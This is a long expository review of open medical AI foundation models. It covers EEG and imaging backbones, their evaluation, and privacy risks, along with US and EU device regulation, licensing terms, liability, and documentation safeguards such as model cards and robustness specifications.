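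Age also matters because it predicts so many diseases. Thapa and colleagues measured SleepFM with the C-index, the chance that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two people falls ill first. SleepFM reached 0.99 for senile dementia, but a model given only age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity reached 0.87. SleepFM's gain over that simpler model is much smaller than the 0.99 alone suggests. Its AUROC of 0.90 for prostate cancer probably depends a good deal on age and sex, which the model also receives.

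Matching people by age removes this help. Kontras and colleagues tested whether sleep EEG that looks "older" than the person could separate people with cognitive impairment from healthy people of the same age, and the best AUROC was 0.592. This marker is indirect, and a model trained directly on dementia might do better. But memory clinics face a similarly hard problem, since most of their patients are old.

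### A model that writes EEG reports

*Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild* (Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun, 2026) introduces CELM, a model that drafts a neurologist's report from up to three hours of EEG. CELM joins an EEG backbone, CBraMod, to a general language model, Qwen3-4B, and only the part connecting them was trained. The data were 9,922 reports and about 11,000 hours of recordings from 9,048 patients at two Boston hospitals, split by patient.

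At one hospital, CELM scored 0.64 for word overlap with the real reports, against 0.31 for the best alternative. Its score fell to 0.39 when the team replaced the EEG with either another patient's EEG or random noise, which shows that CELM uses the recording. But 0.39 is still higher than the best alternative's score with the correct EEG, so part of CELM's lead probably comes from information about the patient's history and how that hospital words its reports.

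Six experts each rated 20 cases and ranked CELM's report first in 98 of 120 comparisons. Some of the experts were biomedical engineers, and all were collaborators or peers of the team. The researchers also checked 30 reports by hand and found that CELM often called mildly abnormal recordings normal, sometimes after describing the abnormality correctly. A neurologist who reads only the conclusion would miss the abnormality.

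### Who can download the weights

The CELM team released its code and data preparation program, but not the reports or recordings, and it plans to gate access to the trained weights. The recordings come from the Harvard Electroencephalography Database, which requires researchers to verify their identity, complete training and sign an agreement. That agreement also prevented the team from using closed language models to grade the reports. The team says CELM is for research only and must not write reports or make diagnoses on its own.

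Lane and colleagues could release CortexMAE's code, models and data sets openly because they trained on recordings that volunteers had given for open research. They also regard working in the open as a protection against misuse. SleepFM is only partly open. Chen and colleagues list it among 30 publicly available models, so outsiders can test it, but they can't rebuild it because its largest training collection belongs to Stanford and another came from a company. Restricting release can also prevent independent evaluation. Kontras and colleagues could not test BrainWave, a promising EEG model, because its developers had not released everything needed to run it.

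### Can a brain recording identify someone?

A brain scan can sometimes be traced to the person it came from, even with the name removed. Finn and colleagues (2015), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, matched fMRI scans of 126 volunteers to scans of the same people from another day, and were right more than 90% of the time. Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, rebuilt faces from head scans, and the software picked the right photograph for 70 of 84 volunteers. Researchers can remove the face from a scan before sharing it, but that doesn't stop someone from matching patterns of brain activity. In both cases the attacker needs a photograph or another scan with a name on it for comparison.

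A recording can also reveal facts that the person never disclosed. SleepFM used one night's sleep recording to estimate age with an average error of 7.3 years, distinguish men from women with an AUROC of 0.86, and predict later Parkinson's disease with an AUROC of 0.93. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that decoding mental states raises privacy concerns, but note that current fMRI methods are imprecise and need the person's cooperation.

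Publishing a model's weights can expose people in its training set if the model has memorised their recordings. For brain data, the greater risk may be to people outside the training set. A company that sells EEG headsets for meditation could download a backbone, run it on its customers' recordings and estimate their risk of illness. It would need labelled examples, and the benchmarks suggest that many of its estimates would be wrong. A wrong estimate could still harm a customer if an insurer or employer believed it.

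Laws cover hospitals better than headset makers. In the United States, the federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, and generally does not reach a company selling directly to consumers. Several states have tried to fill the gap:

- Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, as a kind of biological data that companies need consent to process. The definition covers only data used, or intended to be used, to identify someone.
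- California also acted in 2024. Its definition has no such condition, but it excludes information inferred from non-neural data, and the law mainly lets consumers limit how a business uses sensitive data.
- Montana and Connecticut passed their own provisions in 2025.

The European Union's data protection law gives special protection to health data, including EEGs that clinics record for diagnosis, and to biometric data used to identify a person, but it has no separate category for neural data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.

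These laws mostly govern whoever collects or processes a recording. They barely address whether a developer may publish weights trained on brain data that volunteers gave years earlier. That usually depends on the consent forms and the data set's terms.

### Research use and diagnostic use

Neuroscientists can learn from a model that would be useless for diagnosis. In the age-matched test of sleep EEG, the best specialised model's age estimates were about two years higher for the impaired group than for the healthy group. That difference may reflect how dementia affects sleep, but the AUROC of 0.592 is far too low for diagnosing an individual patient.

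A research finding needs to hold in a separate group of people and persist after removing likely confounders, such as eye movement, drugs and head motion. It doesn't need to be right about each individual. The seizure simulations that Meta supports count as research for now, since a surgeon would need much stronger evidence before using one to decide which tissue to remove.

A diagnostic model has to be accurate for individual patients recorded at other hospitals, and it has to be tested against a realistic comparison group. In Kontras's benchmark, models could distinguish people with sleep apnoea from healthy sleepers, but did worse when the comparison group snored or had mood disorders, as many patients at sleep clinics do. For dementia, a convincing study would recruit people as they arrive at memory clinics, fix the model and its threshold in advance, and follow each patient until the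 diagnosis was clear. It would also take the 178 anatomical measurements from the same scans to see whether the backbone adds anything to them.

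## Who is responsible when an open model reaches a patient?

A hospital that adapts an open model to diagnose its own patients has usually made a medical device, even if it doesn't call the tool one. In the United States and the European Union, device law places responsibility mainly on whoever offers or uses the finished tool for a medical purpose. The open model's developer can usually stay outside device law as long as it doesn't offer the model as a diagnostic product. How much the hospital must prove depends largely on whether it uses the tool only internally.

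### One tool, from testing to sale

Suppose the hospital with the collapsed-lung tool fine-tunes MedSigLIP on its own films instead of fitting a probe. The hospital tests the tool, lets its radiologists use it, and later shares it with an independent hospital in another city.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on old films and silent deployment | No manufacturer yet; an ethics board reviews the study | No manufacturer yet; ethics review, and possibly the rules for clinical investigations |
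| The hospital's own radiologists use the flags | The hospital has made a device, but the FDA does not normally ask it for evidence | The hospital is the maker under an in-house exemption and must document safety and performance |
| The hospital offers the tool to another hospital for diagnosis | The first hospital is the manufacturer and needs FDA clearance | The first hospital is the manufacturer and needs a CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU rules |
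| The hospital publishes the weights for research only | Whoever turns them into a diagnostic tool | Whoever turns them into a diagnostic tool |
| A company sells a product based on the weights | The company | The company |

During testing, US rules for investigational devices exempt a non-invasive diagnostic test if doctors confirm its result by an established method. Silent deployment meets this condition because radiologists read every film as before. Ethics boards have little other guidance, and UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* complains that they use FDA standards to judge research on AI tools, so a university may face more scrutiny than a medical records company whose software does the same job.

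Once radiologists act on the flags, the tool meets the US definition of a device, which includes software intended for use in diagnosis. Congress excluded some decision-support software in 2016, but not software that analyses medical images. The hospital can still often avoid FDA review, because FDA regulations exempt licensed practitioners from registering if they make a device solely for their own practice. The FDA's policy on medical software describes a doctor who creates an app to record patients' heart signals. The doctor doesn't become a manufacturer by letting colleagues in the same group practice use the app, but does become one by promoting it to physicians in general. It is less clear whether a hospital company with dozens of sites could rely on that example.

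If the hospital offers the tool to others for diagnosis, it becomes the manufacturer even if it charges nothing. It would probably apply for 510(k) clearance, which requires showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The FDA has been clearing software that flags collapsed lungs since 2019, so the hospital could compare its tool with an existing device. It would have to state an intended use, test the finished tool with its threshold, run a quality management system and report serious injuries. More than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, by the American Hospital Association's count in 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

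When a hospital publishes a model's weights for research, as Campanella and colleagues did with EAGLE, a second hospital that uses them is responsible for whatever it builds. But a "research only" label would not protect the first hospital if its staff also taught the second how to use the tool on patients.

European rules ask more of a hospital that keeps its tool in-house. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis normally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. Article 5(5) spares a hospital this assessment if it makes a device and uses it only on its own patients. The hospital must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and it has to:

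- make and use the tool under a quality management system;
- justify in writing that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance;
- publish a declaration that identifies the tool;
- keep records of its design and performance that the authorities can check;
- review experience from clinical use and correct faults.

The hospital would find it difficult to write this justification for the collapsed-lung tool, because companies already sell similar products. The hospital might have to show that those products miss too many cases among its patients. A laboratory that builds a tool for tissue slides has more time, because the same requirement starts on 31 December 2030 under the EU's separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics.

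The in-house exemption ends when the hospital transfers the device to another legal entity. A hospital trust can share the device between its own sites but can't give it to an independent hospital, even for free. The independent hospital could build its own in-house device from published weights, but would have to repeat the documentation and justification.

### What Google's terms require

Google is not the manufacturer at any step in the table, and its licence is designed to prevent it from becoming one. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024) cover its downloadable health models wherever the user obtained them. In Google's view, the terms would bind someone who downloaded DuoNeural's copy of MedGemma, even though that copy's page names the wrong licence. The terms also cover "Model Derivatives", which include a fine-tuned MedSigLIP and a small network trained to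 imitate one of Google's models.

Google does not forbid clinical use, which it defines as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, including in a research study. It requires anyone who copies or distributes the models to seek authorisation from a health regulator "when applicable". A hospital has to work out for itself whether this requirement applies to a tool it never shares. If it shares the tool, it must pass on Google's agreement, include Google's restrictions as enforceable terms in its own licence, and mark the files it changed.

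Users must also avoid anything that might lead a health regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. A hospital that advertised "Google reads your X-ray" would clearly break this rule, as well as the clause against suggesting Google's endorsement. But a regulator would judge Google mainly by Google's own marketing and conduct, which the hospital can't control.

Google can end the agreement if a user breaches it, or if Google reasonably determines that a regulator may consider Google the manufacturer in connection with that user's work. The user must then delete every copy of the model and everything derived from it. A hospital that had followed every rule could lose a validated tool, and a company could lose the model underlying a cleared product. Hospitals choose downloadable weights partly so that the developer can't withdraw them, but Google has kept a legal right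 to require their deletion.

Google would struggle to use that right against a hospital it doesn't know about. It also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it can't remotely restrict a model on an offline server. Ant Group kept no comparable right over LingSante, because the MIT licence has no termination clause and doesn't mention regulators. The terms of a licence don't show whether it changes what users do.

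### Can a disclaimer settle the intended use?

MedGemma's model card warns against diagnosing directly from the model's outputs. In the United States, such a warning is evidence of intended use, but regulators can also consider advertising, design and the circumstances of distribution.

In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, a maker of wearable sensors, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop had told users that the feature was not for diagnosis, but the agency replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products in January 2026 and might treat that feature differently now, but a product's function can still outweigh its label.

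European law gives more weight to what the maker states. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain. Brain Products, a competitor, argued that the manufacturer, BioSemi, should have certified it as a medical device. The court held that a product for investigating a bodily process is not a medical device unless its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The ruling applied an older directive, but the current regulation also defines a product's purpose by the manufacturer's labels, instructions, promotional material and statements. A regulator could therefore weigh Google's promotion of MedGemma 2 as a basis for clinical tools against the warning in its model card.

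MedSigLIP would probably not be treated as a diagnostic device, regardless of its disclaimer, because its output of 1,152 numbers cannot be used for diagnosis without adding a classifier and a threshold. US law counts components as devices but exempts companies that make only components from registration and the quality-system rules. MedGemma is a harder case because it can write a chest X-ray report without further training. A derivative such as DeepRadiology's *medgemma1.5-CXR*, whose only evident use is to write such reports, would be the hardest to defend as having no medical purpose.

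A developer's disclaimer helps show who chose the tool's purpose. If Google tells users not to diagnose from the model's output and a hospital does it anyway, the hospital has chosen the medical use.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative devices

The FDA built its frameworks for static devices with specific uses (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about devices that fit those frameworks poorly. Generative AI produces open-ended output such as text, so the paper would cover a product that uses MedGemma to draft X-ray reports but not the collapsed-lung tool, which returns a single score.

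The FDA's discussion paper has no legal force. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations for evidence. It leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Formal policy may take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance followed years later.

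The FDA is considering a test of the final device as users would meet it, rather than of the foundation model alone. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes two parts. A manufacturer would first run benchmarks for medical knowledge, safe behaviour and communication, with the scoring rules and pass marks fixed in advance. It would then seek clinical confirmation, by one or more of these methods:

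- testing on stored inputs from real patients;
- silent deployment, which the FDA calls shadow deployment;
- conversations with standardised patients, who act out a case;
- review of the device's output on real cases by clinicians;
- a prospective study, which the FDA would not require for every device.

The amount of evidence needed would depend on risk, which the FDA proposes to judge by how far the device acts on its own and how much harm a wrong output could do. The scale runs from devices that only give information to devices that act without supervision. Hall Render reports that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive in the agency's view. A company therefore couldn't count on a disclaimer to lower its device's risk category.

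Adrienne Lenz, a device-regulation specialist at a law firm, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the testing plan contains little new, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation amount to the verification and validation that manufacturers already do. Lenz also finds a gap in the paper's 26 questions. Pass marks should follow from a device's design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how a manufacturer should write those requirements for a device whose answers vary.

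### When somebody else's model changes

According to Covington, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and assess updates to a foundation model that another company controls, and suggests contracts and technical controls. A manufacturer might also use a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how it will test them, to make those changes without a new application. Hall Render doubts that manufacturers can specify many generative AI changes in advance.

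Downloaded weights don't change without the user's knowledge, but a device maker who never reread Google's release notes could have kept selling a product affected by MedGemma's missing token.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz is sceptical because the agency has offered a similar trade for other devices but been reluctant to make it in practice. The FDA hasn't settled who would do the monitoring either. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies among the candidates. The developer of an open model would have little to contribute, because it receives no data from the hospitals that run its weights.

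### A confidential file about the foundation model

A device maker that builds on someone else's model may be unable to answer the regulator's questions about it. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. The model's developer would give the agency confidential information, which a device maker could refer to in an application with the developer's permission. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compares this to the arrangement for gel capsules, whose manufacturer may not want to share its recipe with the drug company even though the FDA needs to know it.

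Hall Render lists what a file might contain, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, results for subgroups of patients and commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective for its intended users.

For an open model, the most useful thing to include in the file would probably be a description of the training data. The file could describe to the FDA the licensed scans that MedGemma was trained on and that outsiders can't examine. The device maker still wouldn't see this description, even though it would be responsible for a product that depends on those scans.

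The proposal suits large companies better than the university groups behind many open backbones. Google could help its customers without becoming the manufacturer, which is the aim of its terms. A small research group would have to prepare the file, answer requests from companies it may not know, and keep the information current, with no sales to pay for the work. It might also have moved on to another project by the time a company asked.

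### An ordinary clearance

Hall reports that DeepHealth obtained a 510(k) clearance for Chest XRay, its tool built from a foundation model. The company could use the same route as makers of older software, without any of the arrangements described above, because the tool does a defined job.

DeepHealth describes its foundation model as proprietary, so the clearance doesn't show how the FDA would treat a product with an open backbone. A company that starts from MedSigLIP can give the agency its own test results, but unlike a company that built its own model, it depends on Google for information about what went into the model.

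Existing advice to manufacturers doesn't fill that gap. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025, recommends what to include in an application for any AI device and provides an example model card. But DLA Piper (2025) notes that the draft does not directly address the use of third-party or open-source foundation models.

### What hospitals, doctors and companies asked for

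Patients, providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on its discussion paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech*). Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

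That argument is persuasive for a finished product that a hospital buys, but less so for open weights. A hospital that fine-tunes a backbone and chooses the threshold is the maker of the resulting tool, which Google has never seen. The same principle would then place the burden on the hospital.

Businesses were more concerned about how the FDA would use its risk scale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging devices by their independence and the harm an error could do, but warns against turning the scale into a new classification system, because a small difference in how a company described its device could then bring much heavier duties, and companies might design around the boundaries instead of reducing risk. The Chamber agrees that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, and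 asks for positive criteria with worked examples. It also wants the FDA to test specific tasks rather than general "competency", a word it thinks implies human-like ability.

The Chamber's members include device makers, health systems and developers of foundation models, whose interests conflict over who is responsible. Still, the evidence on backbones strongly supports the Chamber's request for task-specific testing, because a backbone's score on one task is a poor predictor of its score on another.

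*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that, in an earlier round of comments, AdvaMed, which represents device companies, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its approval routes.

None of these comments settles the position of a hospital that builds its own tool. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he thinks regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, and that three other experts support his plan.

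Such rules could replace an exemption written for individual practitioners. They would do less for a community hospital that downloads MedGemma, since the hospital would presumably stay under the present arrangements. It probably also has fewer people able to test the model.

### How the EU's AI Act treats open models

In the EU, the AI Act adds duties to those in medical device law. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for systems whose use could seriously affect health, safety or rights (high-risk systems).

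The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and details of its architecture are exempt from the first two requirements only. This exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

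This relief encourages open release but removes a duty that would help device makers, who need to know how a model behaves and where it fails. Not every downloadable model qualifies. LingSante's MIT licence does, but a model of that size might count as a systemic risk. Google's terms for MedGemma probably don't qualify, because they restrict use and let Google terminate the licence. A pure image encoder such as MedSigLIP probably falls outside the rules for general-purpose models, since the European Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate text, images or video as a criterion.

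The Act's wider exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones. AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The hospital that shares its collapsed-lung tool would therefore have to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight, even under an open licence. An in-house tool needs no notified body, so on the wording of the Act it appears to fall outside the high-risk rules for devices.

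These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, which include medical devices.

The collapsed-lung tool would normally have until August 2028 to comply, but the Act's own list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A tool that decides which patient a doctor sees first might therefore have to comply by December 2027, while one that only reorders the radiologists' reading list has a better case for the later date.

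The rules for devices may change again before then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act's product list where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. If the EU adopts the change, device law would again be the main source of a manufacturer's duties.

### Who pays if a patient is harmed?

Suppose the shared tool misses a collapsed lung, a doctor relies on it, and the patient suffers a lasting injury. The patient could sue the doctor and the second hospital for careless treatment, and the first hospital for supplying a defective product. A claim against Google would be harder to win, because US courts generally hold the supplier of a component liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the product.

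A fault like MedGemma's missing token would therefore be a stronger basis for a claim than MedSigLIP's weak detection of fractures, which Google had published. US courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product. FDA clearance through a 510(k) generally does not protect a manufacturer from injury claims under state law.

Google supplies its models "as is" and excludes liability to the user "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". Those terms alone would not stop a patient's claim, because the patient never accepted them. But users also agree to indemnify Google (cover its losses) when their use of a model injures someone. If a patient won damages from Google, the company could ask the hospital that used the model to pay them, along with Google's legal fees. This clause applies even if the hospital was not careless, although courts may refuse to enforce it in some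 circumstances.

The law may change as doctors and companies argue for their positions. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has proposed a framework for clinical AI liability and calls for clear accountability. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* lists liability for harm from algorithms that change over time as an unresolved question.

EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers software, and companies cannot use contracts to avoid liability to an injured person. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that publishes a backbone for other researchers would probably not be liable. A company that builds the same backbone into a commercial product is liable for defects in the backbone as well as in the rest of the product.

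Patients seldom know that a tool contains an open model, which makes it hard for them to prove what went wrong. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient presents a plausible claim. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

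## Which safeguards and documents have been proposed, and do they work?

Developers, regulators and researchers have proposed safeguards for every stage of an open model's release and use, from the documentation released with the weights to checks that hospitals run years later. Most of these safeguards provide information or rely on users' promises, and few studies have measured whether either leads to safer use. The strongest evidence is for testing a tool on local patients, which also takes the most work.

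### Model cards and data lists

A complete model card would let a hospital rule out an unsuitable model before spending time on it. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. While 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation.

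The team also tested whether adding a card affects downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, both for these models and for 92 similar models that got no new card. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models. In the other batch of 26, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. The team suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the larger batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads. Downloads are also a poor measure of a card's value in medicine, where a good card should sometimes lead a reader not to use the model.

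Documentation looks little better in newer audits. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on Hugging Face. An AI bill of materials lists a model's components and properties in a format that software can read. The lists named data sets for 39.4% of the models, technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. They gave an intended use for none, probably because the software missed information written in ordinary prose. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards and found that about 60% listed uses the developer advises against, while only about 20% discussed how the model reaches its answers. Both audits cover models of every kind, so medical model cards may be better or worse than these averages.

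Several groups have written model card templates for medicine. *SMART* proposes a card in seven sections, with fields for the clinical setting, the limits of the intended use and a plan for monitoring. Its example card covers a model that predicts whether a patient's chronic lung disease will flare up within 12 months. The card limits the model to hospital outpatients aged 40 or older with a confirmed diagnosis, so a clinic can easily check whether its patients fit. *AID-RT*, a card for radiotherapy models, has 198 fields, 131 of them required. A company preparing a product could fill these in from its existing files, but a university group that releases a pretrained model for free has less reason to do so.

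*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, reports that model cards are not yet widely used and that clinicians lack the time, training and manufacturer information to check a tool themselves. It suggests requiring a document like the leaflet in a box of medicine.

The United States adopted a similar requirement and then dropped it. From January 2025, makers of certified health records software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), had to give users a model card with 31 facts about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for it, what data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information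 Technology (ONC) finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes the requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports a saving of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which also cuts 14 certification criteria, so removing the model cards accounts for only part of the saving. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027.

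According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued when it proposed the change that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical utility. That is a fair description of the evidence, but the requirement had been in force for only about a year, and a lack of studies doesn't show that the cards fail. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that regulators misunderstand the value of transparency rules, and notes that randomised trials support fewer than 2% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared. For most tools, then, the maker's account of its own tests is nearly all the evidence a buyer has. Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in a contract. They can also use voluntary collections such as the model card registry of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US industry and hospital group. CHAI's *Case Study* (2026) says the registry helps hospital review committees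 with long queues, but CHAI runs the registry itself.

Lists of training data have a better record than cards in general. Lotfinia and colleagues used RAD-DINO's list to discover that its pretraining data included most of their test films. For Med3DINO, their own 3D backbone, Assefa and colleagues sorted the test collections themselves into five that were in its pretraining data and five that were not. A hospital that wants to test Med3DINO on public scans therefore knows which collections to avoid. The team notes that the list applies only to Med3DINO.

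### Robustness specifications

A robustness specification sets out in advance which tests a tool must pass for a specific use, whereas a model card describes the tests its developer chose to run. Xian and colleagues propose a specification for every task, and point out that the US transparency rules had no detailed robustness requirements even before ONC cut them back.

They contrast two ways of choosing the tests. Security researchers often look for the most damaging change to an image within a mathematical limit. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the limit is

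‖x′ − x‖ < ε

The left side measures the total difference between pixels, and ε is a small number that the tester picks. This method produces clear guarantees, but many of the changes it finds would never happen in a hospital, and common ones, such as blur from a patient who moved, may exceed the limit. Xian and colleagues would first test the faults that staff expect to meet.

One worked example is a copilot that drafts reports from MRI scans. Its developer would have to show that it handles scanners from the four largest makers, common image faults, cropped or low-resolution images, typing errors in the instructions, and conversations of up to 15 turns that compare up to five images. The copilot may refuse very poor scans, and the developer must also test it on images that aren't MRI scans. The example lists ten such items but gives no pass marks or numbers of cases. It would still be useful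 to a hospital with a scanner from a maker outside those four, which would learn that nobody had promised anything about its images.

The table sketches a specification for the collapsed-lung tool. The pass marks are examples, and a hospital would set its own according to the harm each failure could cause.

| Situation | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The patient lies in bed and staff use a portable machine | Compare sensitivity with that for standing patients | No more than 5 points lower |
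| The patient already has a chest drain | Measure sensitivity only in patients without a drain | At least 85% |
| The film is tilted, cropped or too dark | Alter 200 films and compare the flags before and after | Fewer than 5 flags change |
| The hospital buys a new scanner | Repeat the local test on its first films | Same marks as before |
| Someone sends a film of a knee | Submit 50 films of other body parts | The software rejects them all |

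The row about chest drains covers a likely shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so many positive training films show one, and a probe could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It would then score well on old films but miss the untreated patients for whom the hospital built the tool. The last row shows that the hospital has to add a separate check to reject the wrong kind of film, because a linear probe gives a score for any image, including one of a knee.

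Xian and colleagues propose specifications but have not tested whether tools that have one fail less often. A specification also covers only failures that somebody thought of, and hardly anyone would have listed a missing end-of-image token.

### Reporting guidelines

Journals and researchers also use checklists of what a paper about a medical prediction model should report. The best known, TRIPOD+AI, has 27 items. FUTURE-AI, an international consensus guideline, covers the whole life of a tool. Its name stands for fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

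A checklist can make a paper clearer, but it does not ensure that outsiders can check the model or repeat the work. *Multicenter Clinical Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Classification Model*, a study of a tool for images of the throat, includes the TRIPOD+AI checklist in its supplement. The researchers did not release the data or code because they had no ethics permission to do so.

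Papers also tend to report the easiest items. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* reviewed 36 studies, and 35 of them described their data set. Only four made data or code available, two explained how to handle poor-quality data at the bedside, and one had a plan for monitoring the tool in use. A hospital that wants to install such a tool most needs the information about poor-quality data and monitoring. The review doesn't show whether studies that followed a guideline did better than those that didn't.

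### Gates and licences

A developer releasing model weights can choose who gets them and on what terms. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025) recorded the terms of 45 models used in health care, with a search that runs to September 2026. Nineteen of them (42%) had gated access to the weights. Sixteen had a standard open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0, and 15 of those had no gate. Six declared no licence at all, which leaves users without clear permission to do anything with them.

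The table compares three models from different developers. H-Optimus-1 is a pathology backbone from the company Bioptimus.

| | MedGemma (Google) | H-Optimus-1 (Bioptimus) | Merlin (Stanford) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Google's own health terms | Creative Commons, non-commercial, no derivatives | MIT |
| Diagnosis of patients | Allowed, with a regulator's authorisation where the law requires it | Forbidden | No restriction in the licence |
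| Building a commercial device | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Sharing a fine-tuned copy | Allowed if Google's restrictions go with it | Forbidden | Allowed with the licence notice |

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, misleading claims of expertise in health, and automated decisions that affect people's well-being in areas such as health care. The first two are fairly clear, but the third is harder to apply to the collapsed-lung tool. A person makes the decision if a radiologist reads every film, but a tool that moves unflagged films to the end of a long queue has in effect decided who waits. The policy doesn't define where an automated decision begins.

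Bioptimus is much stricter and forbids any use of its models in diagnosis or in developing a medical device. Terms like these mainly bind people who were likely to be careful anyway. A manufacturer with lawyers will choose another model, while a clinic that runs the weights offline may never read the terms. The terms do give the developer some legal protection.

The ban on derivatives can make safety problems harder to find. Alkaeed and colleagues found the ban in four leading pathology backbones (CONCH, UNI 2, Virchow2 and TITAN), and point out that the main reason to release a model openly is to let others fine-tune it on local patients and share the result. Campanella and colleagues could publish EAGLE, their lung cancer tool, because they built it on Prov-GigaPath, which has the Apache 2.0 licence. Rakaee and colleagues were then able to test EAGLE in Boston, and found that it did worse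 for Asian patients. If EAGLE had been built on UNI 2 or Virchow2, its team would have needed special permission to share the weights, and the weakness might have gone unnoticed.

A model's licence can also conflict with its download conditions or ethics statement. Users must accept a research-use condition to download Prov-GigaPath, but its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't include that condition. The licence allows anyone to pass on a copy, so a second user could get the same file without seeing the condition. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical language model, also has an Apache 2.0 licence, but a separate ethics statement restricts clinical and commercial use.

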